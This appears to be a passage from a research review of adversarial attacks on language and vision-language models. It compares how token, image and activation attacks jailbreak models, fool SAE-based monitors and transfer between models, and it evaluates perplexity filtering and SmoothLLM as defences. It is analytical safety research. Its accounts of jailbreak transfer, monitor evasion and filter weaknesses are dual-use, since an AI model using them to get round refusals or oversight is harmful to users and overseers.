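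One method can beat another on a feature that both barely activate, so these figures don't show how often a search succeeds. Luck also affects how strongly a search activates a feature. When the researchers repeated GCG from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically varied by 20% of the feature's strongest known activation on real text. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no suitable prompt exists.

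GCG's prompts were mostly gibberish that mixed languages, punctuation and pieces of words. Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a penalty for unpredictable text would help. Strong penalties lowered the activation, and a mild penalty didn't make it easier to see what the feature responds to. Three people rated prompts for 60 features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches real examples). Ratings rose with activation (correlation of 0.65 for plain GCG). Prompts that activated a feature more strongly than any known real text almost always contained a recognisable pattern, even without the penalty.

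A prompt that activates a "magnet" feature very strongly is likely to mention magnets. When the researchers searched for text that activates features for both magnets and Marvel films, they found text that included "Stark magnet" (Stark is a Marvel character's surname). The raters saw a description of each feature and examples of real text, which made patterns easier to spot. Even so, this result suggests that an attacker would struggle to activate a text feature very strongly without leaving visible traces of its concept. Weak activation may be much easier to hide.

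### Patches with recognisable objects

*Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) uses "feature-level" in a different sense. Its features are visible things in a picture, such as coloured balls, and its search optimises the classifier's output rather than the activation of an internal feature. The experiments are still useful because they test whether a classifier uses a particular visual feature.

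The researchers attacked ResNet50, a classifier trained on ImageNet. They changed the numbers inside an image generator to produce a square patch covering a sixteenth of the photograph. They searched for patches that produced a chosen label on many photographs and in many positions. Because the generator was trained on real pictures, its patches tended to contain shapes that people could describe, whereas patches optimised pixel by pixel mostly contained fine, meaningless texture.

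Casper and colleagues searched for patches that would make ResNet50 label bees as flies, and the resulting patches contained coloured circles. They guessed that a real object with coloured circles might have the same effect, so they pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. ResNet50 classified the original photograph as a bee with 55% confidence and the edited one as a fly with 97% confidence.

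The traffic light gives direct evidence that ResNet50 uses some visual feature of this kind, but it doesn't show whether the colours, the circles or something else matters most. It also doesn't show how often such attacks work. For most of these attacks, the researchers tried up to ten objects, and they present the six of 50 photographs in which the chosen object most increased the model's confidence in the target label.

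The patches also worked in the physical world. Casper and colleagues made 100 of them, printed the ten best and photographed each beside nine objects. ResNet50's average confidence in the target label was 31%, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, so some patches worked well and others hardly at all. An optimised patch can be far more effective than a picture of the target object. In a separate digital test, pasting in a small photograph of the target gave an average confidence of only 0.24%.

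### Changing one token to alter an SAE's features

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) searched for inputs that change a model's internal features. They used public sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, and allowed the attacker to change only one token of a text. Their main results use an SAE with about 131,000 features at layer 30 of Gemma 2 9B.

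The texts were harmful requests, news headlines, film reviews and sentences about art. The researchers added the words "The previous sentence is about" to each text and applied the SAE to the activation at the last token, where they expected the model to represent the topic. They then tried four kinds of attack:

| | Change the text's features in any direction | Imitate an unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
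| All active features | Make them differ as much as possible from the original ones | Make them resemble those of the other text |
| One feature | Switch off one of the most active features, or switch on one of the least active | Switch on a feature that is active only for the other text, or switch off one that is active only for the original |

The search is a version of GCG that judges each candidate token by its effect on the SAE's features. For a text of n tokens, the researchers ran n + 1 attacks, one for each position and one that added a token at the end. They report the average, so an attacker who could choose the best position would probably do better.

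To compare two texts, they take the k most active features for each and calculate

overlap = number of features in both sets / k

where k is the number of features active for the unrelated text. Suppose, with invented features, that k is 4 and that a question about watches activates "clocks", "machines", "questions" and "explanations". A request about insider trading activates "finance", "crime", "instructions" and "explanations". The texts share one feature, so the overlap is 25%. If a changed token brings "machines" into the request's top four in place of "finance", the overlap doubles to 50%.

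This measure ignores how strong each feature is. If "finance" had a strength of 2.01 and "machines" had 1.99, a shift of 0.03 could swap their order. A large change in overlap can therefore come from many small changes near the cut-off.

### Which features the attacks could move

Attacks on the whole set of features nearly doubled the overlap with an unrelated text. When the aim was only to change the features, the overlap with the original fell to roughly 20% to 30%. Three successful examples show what the changes looked like:

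| Original text | Changed token | Overlap with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request for a tutorial on insider trading | "commit" to "Ethereum" | A question about how watches work | 28.7% | 57.9% |
| "Federated sales decline in August" | "sales" to "defenses" | A headline about an athlete | 27.1% | 61.3% |
| "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" | "Depot" to "UITableView" | The original text | 100% | 23.8% |

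Li and colleagues assume that changing one token changes the meaning of a text only slightly, which is doubtful for short headlines. "Federated defenses decline in August" no longer mentions business and could easily be about sport, so it may be right for the SAE's features to move towards those of a sports headline. The researchers also don't report the effect of randomly chosen tokens. A programming term such as "UITableView" might disrupt the features of a business headline even if it were picked at random.

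The researchers also attacked single features. When they chose features that were active for one text but not the other, they could switch on more than 60% and switch off about 90%. For the headline "Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut", replacing "bounce" with "estate" raised one feature's rank from 9,715th to ninth.

A feature counts as switched on if its activation is above zero. Cardoso and colleagues used a much stricter test, which compares the activation a prompt produces with the strongest activation on real text. The two results are compatible if odd tokens can easily activate a feature weakly, while strong activation usually requires recognisable evidence of the concept.

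No single token could switch on the features chosen for having the lowest activation on a text. The researchers suggest that most of these were "dead" features, which never activate on any input. Some may instead work normally but have been too far below their threshold for one token to activate them. Researchers could test these explanations by repeating the experiment using only features known to activate on other texts.

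Li and colleagues also attacked two features with clear labels on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features. One responds to verbs such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In a sentence about a man who hurled a radio, changing "several times" to "Mesozoic times" switched the feature off at the unchanged word "hurled". The SAE read the activation at that word, so the result doesn't depend on the added phrase about the previous sentence.

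### Synonyms and the stable part of the reading

Ordinary changes of wording also affect the features. Li and colleagues had another language model write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The average overlap with the original's features was between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and SAE. The targeted attacks came within about 15 percentage points of that level, so an attacked text could share nearly as many features with an unrelated text as with a reworded version of itself.

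The synonyms didn't switch any of the individually selected features on or off. The failure to switch features on isn't informative, because the features selected for that test were the least active ones, which even the optimised attacks couldn't activate. But a text's most active features also survived ordinary rewording, so the fall in overlap must come from weaker features. An optimised token could often remove even the most active ones.

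### What the probes detected

To find out whether the attacks had changed more than the SAE's features, Li and colleagues trained probes directly on the models' activations. Each probe detected one broad property, such as whether a request was harmful. The researchers then applied each probe to 600 attacked texts and measured how much more often it missed the property than it had in the original texts. The table gives the increase in percentage points:

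| Model | Harmful request | Business news | Positive review | Art or humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The study's main finding is that the SAE's features changed a great deal while the broad topic remained easy to detect in the activations. A change in an SAE feature therefore isn't enough to show that an attacker has changed how the model represents the text. An attacker might also cause a monitor that relies on SAE features to misclassify a request that the model still represents accurately.

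Li and colleagues go further and say that the attacks don't notably affect the model's activations. But an SAE computes its features from the activation alone, so an attack can change the features only by changing the activation. The probes can't establish that this change is small, because each probe measures a single direction, and an activation can move far at right angles to it without affecting the result. A request for help to "Ethereum insider trading" is still recognisably harmful, but the model may represent its details quite differently. Measuring how far the activations moved and testing probes for narrower concepts would show how much else changed.

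The attack targeted the SAE, not the probes. The probes' stability shows that an attack on an SAE tends not to affect these probes. It does not show that they would withstand an attack aimed at them.

It is less clear whether the models behaved differently. Li and colleagues had them complete the phrase "The previous sentence is about" and read the completions, which sometimes differed but rarely mentioned the inserted token. The researchers give examples but no count, and didn't test whether switching on a feature made the model write about that feature's concept.

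### Internal changes that affect behaviour

Other experiments show that changing internal features can affect behaviour, at least when researchers change them from inside the model. Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, amplified small groups of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B while it answered harmful requests. An automatic judge rated 17.4% of the replies as more harmful than the model's normal reply. With harmless versions of the same requests, the figure was 6.0%, so the effect depended partly on the request. The researchers don't report amplifying random features for comparison.

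Das and colleagues also adapted the attack by Li and colleagues, this time adding three tokens to each request. This appears to be the attack that produced 26 replies with the highest harmfulness score from 265 requests. They don't say how many replies received that score without the attack, so the result doesn't show how much the added tokens changed the model's behaviour.

A feature can also influence output that has nothing to do with its label. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs of SAE features with unrelated meanings but overlapping directions in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. Steering along one feature's direction made words associated with the other more likely. The effect grew with the overlap, but was much weaker in GPT-2 Small. Superposition predicts this interference. An attacker could therefore switch on the intended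 feature and still push the output towards a different concept.

The best evidence that an input can change behaviour through a chosen internal target comes from work on refusal. In *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025) searched for suffixes that move a harmful request's activations into the region that a probe classifies as harmless. On four chat models with up to 3 billion weights, this version of the attack produced harmful answers to 80% to 91% of requests. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 0% to 85%, depending on the model. Random tokens in the same positions didn't shift the activations in the same way, so the effect came from the search.

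Changing the activations at one layer wasn't always enough. In a test on the smallest Llama model, suffixes that fooled a probe at a single early layer never worked. Later layers moved the activation back towards the harmful side, and the model refused. When the search targeted three layers spread through the network, every attempt succeeded. The change has to last until the layers that determine the answer, and measuring only one layer can't confirm that it does.

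This helps explain the contrast with the one-token attacks. Winninger and colleagues chose a direction that earlier experiments had shown the model uses to decide whether to refuse, and they checked the model's replies. Li and colleagues mostly chose features by how active they were, without first testing whether the model used them. The two studies also differ in the number of tokens and layers involved, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of choosing a feature the model uses.

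### Why editing activations gives more control than choosing tokens

Adding a direction inside a model often works better than searching for an input that has the same effect. One reason is the number of choices available. Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, compared the two approaches on Pythia-70M, which has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens and represents each token as a vector of 512 numbers. Choosing one token provides

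log₂ 50,304 ≈ 15.6 bits

of control, where one bit is a choice between two options. Each number in the vector has 16 bits, so someone who can edit the whole vector has up to

512 × 16 = 8,192 bits

or about 525 times as many. If control over the output depends on the number of bits, editing one token's activations should determine far more of the output than replacing the token.

Fort tested this by trying to make the model produce a random sequence of tokens. In one set of attacks, the search edited the vectors of the first few tokens just before they entered the first layer. In the other, it replaced the tokens themselves. The number of output tokens under the attacker's control is the length at which the attack's success rate falls to 50%:

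| | Replacing a token | Editing its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Bits available per input token | 15.6 | 8,192 |
| Output tokens controlled per input token | 0.12 | 24.2 |
| Input bits needed per output bit | 8.3 | 21.7 |

An attacker needs to replace about eight tokens to control one output token, but can control about 24 output tokens by editing the activations of a single token. Editing activations is therefore about 200 times as effective per token, but the activations of a token contain 525 times as many bits as the token itself. Replacing tokens thus gives more control per bit, perhaps because the model has learned to respond to tokens but not to arbitrary vectors.

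Editing more vectors controlled more output tokens, roughly in proportion. In Pythia-1.4B, whose vectors have 2,048 numbers, editing one token's activations controlled about 120 output tokens. In another demonstration, changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers for the word "A" made a model answer a simple sum with "turtle", and changing all of them made it recite a poem.

These figures are for models with 33 million to 2.8 billion weights, and the comparison with token replacement covers only the smallest Pythia model. The estimate for tokens is a lower limit, because Fort searched one position at a time and might have missed better combinations. Random sequences are also particularly hard targets, and an ordinary sentence should need fewer bits because the model already assigns some of its words a high probability.

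The same reasoning may help explain why pictures give an attacker more control than suffixes do. With a budget of 16/255, each colour value can have up to 33 settings, or about 5 bits. A 224-by-224-pixel picture therefore offers about 760,000 bits, while a suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 offers about 312. This fits the results on LLaVA, where altered pictures produced an exact sentence far more often than GCG suffixes did. But the number of bits is only a rough guide, because the image encoder may discard much of what the attacker changes.

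The activations a prompt can produce are also limited. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under realistic assumptions about how developers initialise and train a model, the probability that any prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation is zero. The basic reason is that prompts can be listed one by one, so they reach only separate points in a continuous space, and adding a steering direction almost always leads to a point between them.

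They tested this on three chat models with about 1 billion weights or fewer. At every position in a prompt, a program tried each token in the vocabulary until one reproduced the recorded activation. The program recovered the original prompts exactly from normal activations but failed at the first token every time with steered ones. When the researchers forced it to accept the closest token, it mostly reconstructed the original prompt, and the model then gave its unsteered answer.

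The test considered only prompts of the same length as the original. The proof also assumes perfect numerical precision, whereas computers round numbers. More importantly for an attacker, the theorem rules out exactly matching a steered activation but not producing a similar effect. The suffixes Winninger and colleagues found moved activations across the boundary between refusing and complying without an exact match. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can get to a steered activation.

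## Whether an attack built on one model works on another

Most attackers don't have the weights of commercial models, so they have to optimise their input on an open model and hope that it transfers. In two 2024 studies, image jailbreaks almost completely failed to transfer between vision-language models, even though earlier results had given good reason to expect success. Universal perturbations made for one image classifier had changed at least 39% of labels on others, and GCG suffixes made on open models had worked on GPT-3.5.

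### Image jailbreaks that didn't transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They optimised images on one model at a time to make harmful answers more likely, and used Claude 3 Opus to grade how harmful and useful the replies were. Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised on, usually within 500 gradient steps, but had little or no effect on any other, even one that shared the same image encoder or language model.

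Optimising an image on eight models at once didn't make it work on other models. The researchers tried this with three groups of eight, and each image jailbroke every model in its group but none outside it. The search took about as many steps for eight models as for one. A picture has so many adjustable colour values that the search may have found a separate weakness in each model instead of one they all share.

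Schaeffer and colleagues then tested closely related models. Each model consisted of an image encoder, a language model and a projector, a small network that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can read. When two models started from identical components and differed only in the target's extra training data, an attack built on the first raised the target's score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The model the attack was built on scored about 87.5%. Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. An image made after one pass through the data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with 30% without an attack.

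Optimising the noise on eight models closely related to the target brought the score near its maximum, except on a version whose projector was trained in a separate stage. An attacker is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a commercial model.

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, studied Chameleon, a family of models that converts each picture into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Gradients can't pass through this conversion, so the researchers trained two "shortcut" networks to approximate it. One outputs a mixture of vocabulary tokens, and the other outputs vectors directly. The table gives the share of 80 harmful requests that each attack got answered, after optimisation on ten other requests:

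| Attack made on Chameleon-7B | Chameleon-7B | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Image, token shortcut | 53.8% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Image, vector shortcut | 72.5% | 0% | 10.0% |
| GCG text | 50.0% | 6.3% | 41.3% |

On LLaVA, the images increased the number of successful requests by only one out of 80. The images with the highest score on Chameleon-7B are also a poor test of transfer, because the vector shortcut gave them an advantage that a real attacker wouldn't have. In a separate test with one image per request, their success rate on Chameleon-7B fell from 70.0% to zero when the researchers restored the normal conversion. Images made with the token shortcut still succeeded on 47.5% of requests, so their failure on other models is better evidence about transfer.

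The text attack transferred better but inconsistently. When Rando and colleagues optimised it on 20 requests instead of 10, it succeeded on LLaVA 7.5% of the time, slightly below the rate without an attack.

### Changes to the input and changes to the representation

Gupta and colleagues argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* that whether an attack transfers depends mainly on where it enters the model. Two networks can give identical outputs while storing the same information along different directions. An attack on the input then works equally well on both, but an attack on the internal representation may work on only one.

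Their derivation uses a simple network that converts an input x into a representation φ(x) with H dimensions and then reads off a number:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The vector w is called the readout. A second network stores the representation differently, as Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix. Its readout is Qᵀw, which exactly compensates:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The two networks produce the same output for every input, including one that an attacker has altered. If the attacker instead adds a vector v to each network's representation, the first network's output changes by w · v and the second's by (Qᵀw) · v. The two changes are equal for every v only if Qᵀw = w, meaning that Q leaves the readout unchanged.

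For example, let φ(x) be (2, 1) and w be (1, 0), so the output is 2. If the second network stores the two entries in the opposite order, its representation is (1, 2), its readout is (0, 1) and its output is also 2. Adding (1, 0) to both representations raises the first output to 3 and leaves the second at 2.

The most effective v of a given length points along w. The share of its effect that carries over to the second network is

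R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖²

If Q is a random rotation, Qw points in a random direction, and R is the cosine similarity between that direction and w. In a space with many dimensions, R is close to normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√H. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is therefore about

√(2/(πH))

For H = 4,096, a typical width for a language model with 7 or 8 billion weights, this is about 1.2%. Half the time, the remaining effect points the wrong way. The chance that at least a tenth of the original effect remains, in either direction, is less than three in a billion.

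### Experiments on classifiers and language models

Gupta and colleagues tested whether attacks on pixels and on internal activations transfer between ten ResNet18 image classifiers. Universal perturbations optimised on the pixels worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the original, or slightly worse. When they instead optimised a change to the activations at an intermediate layer, it worked on the original network but not on others with the same design.

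For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are vectors placed before the user's request that don't have to correspond to real tokens. They optimised 80 such vectors to make a model comply with harmful requests, then inserted the same vectors into other models of the same width. The soft prompts almost never worked on independently developed models. The researchers also moved soft prompts between 13 versions of one Llama model, made by fine-tuning it on three datasets and saving copies along the way. These soft prompts often worked as well on another version as on the version they were optimised on.

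The average cosine similarity between activations was above 0.9 for the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for independent models, which fits the derivation. But the searches were unstable, and a soft prompt's success even on its original model depended heavily on the random starting point. A failure to transfer is less informative when the attack was already weak on its original model.

Text attacks on vision-language models did transfer. The researchers optimised GCG suffixes on pairs of models from a set of 16 and tested them, without images, on the other 14. Every suffix worked on some unseen models, with success rates from 0% to 100%. Some unseen models had the same language model as a model used to optimise the suffix and differed in the image encoder, which a text-only test doesn't use, so part of this success is transfer between nearly identical models.

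Finally, Gupta and colleagues looked for where image attacks lose their effect. For the same photograph, the projector's output vectors differed greatly between models, but models that shared a language model had very similar activations by its last layer. When the researchers skipped the image and optimised the projector's output directly, the attacks transferred. They conclude that images behave like attacks on the representation because each model's projector handles them differently. An attacker who can only submit images cannot set the projector's output directly, so the experiment does not give them a way to make attacks transfer.

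### What the derivation leaves out

The 1.2% figure applies to networks whose directions are unrelated. Networks that learned from similar data may be more closely related, and fine-tuned copies certainly are. Still, there is some evidence that independent models differ partly by a rotation. Some of the independent language models scored as high as 0.99 on CKA, a similarity measure that ignores rotations, even though the cosine similarity between their activations was low.

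A more serious problem is that two vision-language models that computed the same function would respond identically to any picture, so a picture that jailbroke one would jailbreak the other, however differently their projectors worked. The transfer failures that Schaeffer and colleagues found therefore show that the models respond differently to noise, even if they give similar answers about normal photographs. The projector may cause this difference, but that doesn't follow from the derivation.

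Noise optimised for an internal feature may also transfer to another model. The attacker defines the goal in one model's representation but delivers the attack through the pixels. If the noise contains predictive patterns from real photographs, another network may have learned them too, even if it stores the concept along a completely different direction. If the noise works through interference between features, it should transfer only to networks whose features overlap in similar ways.

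Nor does attacking the input make transfer independent of the representation. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried 33 text-based jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests and 20 open models. To compare two models, they recorded activations for 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt in each model. The similarity is

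number of neighbour links found in both models / number found in either

They then measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. The predictions were never poor for highly similar models, but they were also good for some dissimilar pairs. This measures whether the same jailbreaks work on both models, not how often jailbreaks succeed overall.

To test whether similar representations cause jailbreaks to transfer, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions. This made the two models' representations more similar, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more effective on the model it had copied. An attacker could in principle do the same with a commercial model by collecting its ordinary answers, though these experiments used only open models.

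These results are compatible with the derivation because the similarity measure depends only on which prompts lie close together. Two networks related by a rotation would score 1, and input attacks would transfer perfectly between them, but representation attacks would fail. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, a later version of the paper, also reports that jailbreaks transfer far more often when they give the model a persona than when they disguise the request with a cipher. It suggests that cipher attacks depend more on the quirks of individual models.

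### Shared encoders and common ancestors

Many vision-language models use a publicly available image encoder. Zini and colleagues point out that an attacker can optimise a picture on the encoder alone and then use it against any system that contains the same encoder. The attacker doesn't need the weights of the language model or the projector.

In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that for an attack to transfer this way, the noise must first affect the target's encoder, and the change must then survive the projector and the language model and alter the answer. They optimised noise on a CLIP encoder with a budget of 8/255 and counted how often it spoiled a model's description of the picture. The attack succeeded 55.4% of the time on LLaVA, which also uses CLIP, compared with 39.0% on Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2% on InternVL3. A closely matching encoder seems to help,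 but the attack doesn't require one and often fails even when the target has one.

One reason may be that a language model doesn't rely on the parts of a picture that matter most to the encoder. Zhang and colleagues compared the most important 20% of patches for LLaVA with those for a CLIP encoder of the type it uses. The two sets overlapped about as much as two random selections would (0.112 compared with about 0.11, measured as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either). Their method concentrates the noise on the parts of the picture that match a written description, which predict somewhat better what LLaVA uses.

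These attacks only had to make a model describe a picture incorrectly, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues needed the picture to make a model answer harmful requests. Developers train all vision-language models to recognise what a picture shows, so the models may well share weaknesses in recognition. There is less reason to expect the same noise to switch off refusal in different models.

The target may also be a fine-tuned version of a public model. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that probes on the activations of a public Llama 2 chat model could predict, with around 75% accuracy or more, whether a text jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned version not used to train the probes. An attacker can therefore select promising jailbreaks without access to the fine-tuned model.

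*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) describes attacking robot-control models with patches optimised on the public models they were built from. The patches did little better than random ones on π0.5, which was built from PaliGemma-3B. The paper attributes this to π0.5's training, which changed many of PaliGemma's weights, and to the way π0.5 plans its movements by repeatedly refining a noisy draft, which smooths out the disturbance. The experiment doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

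Similar defences can also make models more alike. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that simple gradient attacks transferred poorly between ordinary classifiers but better between adversarially trained ones, even when their designs differed. *AnchorRep* (2026) instead trains a language model's representations of harmful prompts away from those of other models. By the derivation, rotating the representation alone would not stop an attack on the input, so the training has to change how the model responds.

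### Images that transfer to commercial models

Recent attacks on commercial models show that altered pictures can transfer very well when the aim is to make the model misidentify what they show. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that alters photographs so that models describe a different picture chosen by the attacker. The researchers optimised the noise on five open models, including three versions of CLIP, with a budget of 16/255. The search made the activations for the altered photograph resemble those for the target picture, overall and in groups of similar patches. It also varied brightness and colour balance so that the noise would not depend on their exact values.

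In August 2026 the researchers tested 1,000 pairs of pictures on recent commercial models. Each model described the altered photograph and the target picture, and GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions. A score of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as a success:

| Model | Better of two earlier methods | New method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
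| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Chance matches can't explain these rates, because in a test on six slightly older commercial models, the weakest method succeeded 0.1% of the time under the same rules. The new method averaged 75.0% in that test. Another paper, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7 with a related method.

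Jia and colleagues also tested what made the noise transfer, using 100 pairs of pictures on the six older models. The full method succeeded 85.5% of the time, compared with 69.2% without patch matching and 67.5% without the changes in brightness and colour. Noise that works under varied conditions on several encoders probably relies more on patterns that many models recognise.

The same study tested AnyAttack, the noise generator in VisInject's second stage. It conveyed the target picture in 0.4% to 0.9% of cases on the six commercial models and in 0.5% to 2.3% on six open ones. AnyAttack therefore rarely conveys even the subject of an ordinary photograph, which strengthens the case that the second stage caused much of VisInject's failure.

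Jailbreaks are still harder to transfer between models than descriptions. Cui and colleagues report that a universal jailbreak image raised the average success rate on three small commercial models from 20.0% to 32.3%. The image's patterns look more like text than static. Text attacks have lost their apparent advantage, since the GCG attacks that Hofer and colleagues transferred to GPT-5 rarely worked. Whether an attack transfers therefore seems to depend at least as much on the attacker's aim as on whether the attack uses text or images.

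The successful image attacks target the representations of open models, yet they also work on commercial models whose representations are secret. This is direct evidence that noise aimed at internal activations can transfer when added to an image's pixels. However, the noise imitates everything the encoders detect in a target picture, and the researchers could measure only the commercial models' descriptions of the images. To test whether noise for a single feature transfers, researchers could train SAEs on two open encoders and pair features that respond to the same photographs. They could then optimise noise to activate a feature in one encoder and measure its partner's activation in the other, with random noise of the same size as a baseline.

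## Filtering and smoothing inputs

Some attacks transfer between models, so keeping a model's weights secret isn't enough to protect it. An operator can also inspect each input before the model answers it, or alter the input to try to break the attack. Operators can use these defences without knowing the model's internal features, unlike filters that read activations.

### Perplexity

The simplest text filter measures how surprising a prompt is to a language model. For a prompt of t tokens, x₁ to xₜ, the perplexity is

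PPL = exp[−(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)]

A perplexity of 50 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between 50 equally likely tokens at every step. An example with invented probabilities compares a readable string with a garbled one:

| Text | Probability of each token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| "The kettle is boiling" | 0.1, 0.0005, 0.2, 0.1 | 32 |
| "kettle }] The similarly" | 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.0001 | 10,000 |

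Strings found by GCG tend to have high perplexity because their tokens are often uncommon and seldom follow from one another. But a single odd token can also give a short text high perplexity. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 assigns a perplexity of 137 to "This film is good" and 1,045 to "This film is goodd".

### The filters of 2023

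Two groups tested perplexity filters within months of GCG's release. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried a plain filter, which scores the whole prompt, and a windowed one, which scores it in chunks of ten tokens and flags it if any chunk exceeds the limit. They set each limit at the highest value among the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard collection, so that none of these requests would trigger the filter without a suffix. They then measured false alarms on ordinary instructions:

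| Model | GCG attacks missed, plain | GCG attacks missed, windowed | False alarms, plain | False alarms, windowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0% | 0% | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 0% | 0% | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 1% | 0% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 0% | 0% | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 0.2% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Detection was almost perfect, but the filter also rejected nearly one in ten legitimate prompts, which Jain and colleagues concluded no service could accept. They suggested using the filter to decide which prompts need further checks. The windowed filter also caught about 80% of attacks by attackers who knew about it. They attributed this to the weakness of the search methods available at the time.

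In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 GCG prompts and 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts scored above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Most of those were very short, whereas a GCG prompt contains a whole request and a long suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. On test data, it caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks (98.9%) but none of 23 human-written jailbreaks.

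The classifier's overall score implies about one false alarm among roughly 26,000 ordinary test prompts, far below the plain filter's rate of 6.3%. But the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, and Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge that they would need data closer to what people really type.

Optimised prompts can also be made fluent, in which case their perplexity no longer gives them away.

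### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that a filter catches 99% of attacks and flags only 1% of honest prompts, and that one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. A million prompts then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 honest prompts. The filter flags 99 of the attacks and 9,999 of the honest prompts, so the share of alarms that are real is

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

The filter classifies 99% of all prompts correctly, but if one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. If one prompt in 100 were an attack, half the alarms would be real. The plain filter has an average false-alarm rate of 6.3%, so with one attack in 10,000 prompts, only about one alarm in 630 would be real, even if it caught every attack.

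False alarms also affect some users much more than others. Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity in short prompts that contained code, mathematical expressions, languages other than English, misspellings or unusual symbols. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's models, adds web addresses to the list. Serial numbers, file hashes and other identifiers should cause the same problem, because a model can't predict their characters.

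An operator might respond only to accounts that trigger many alarms, but some honest users could trigger many too. A programmer who pastes in error logs, or someone who writes in a language the scoring model handles poorly, could trigger the filter every day. The method would work well if false alarms were independent, because an honest user would then rarely trigger several.

### Random edits and a majority vote

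GCG suffixes are fragile, and changing a tenth of a suffix's characters is often enough to stop it from working. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, turned this into a defence:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q% of the characters in each.
2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Use an automatic judge to decide which answers are jailbroken.
4. Return a randomly chosen answer from the majority side.

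The edits cover the whole prompt, so the defence doesn't depend on detecting or locating a suffix. Without the defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama 2. With more than six copies and enough random character replacements, both rates fell below 1%. Even two copies, which require one extra query, reduced the rate on Vicuna to 13.9%.

The paper's guarantee depends on an assumption about the suffix, which is that the attack fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change. If α is the probability that a randomly edited copy breaks the attack, the chance that the defence succeeds is

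Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t from N/2 to N

Here t is the number of copies on which the attack fails, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose them. The average attack prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Editing 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of which fall in the suffix. If five changes are enough to break the attack, α is about 99% and the vote almost never fails.

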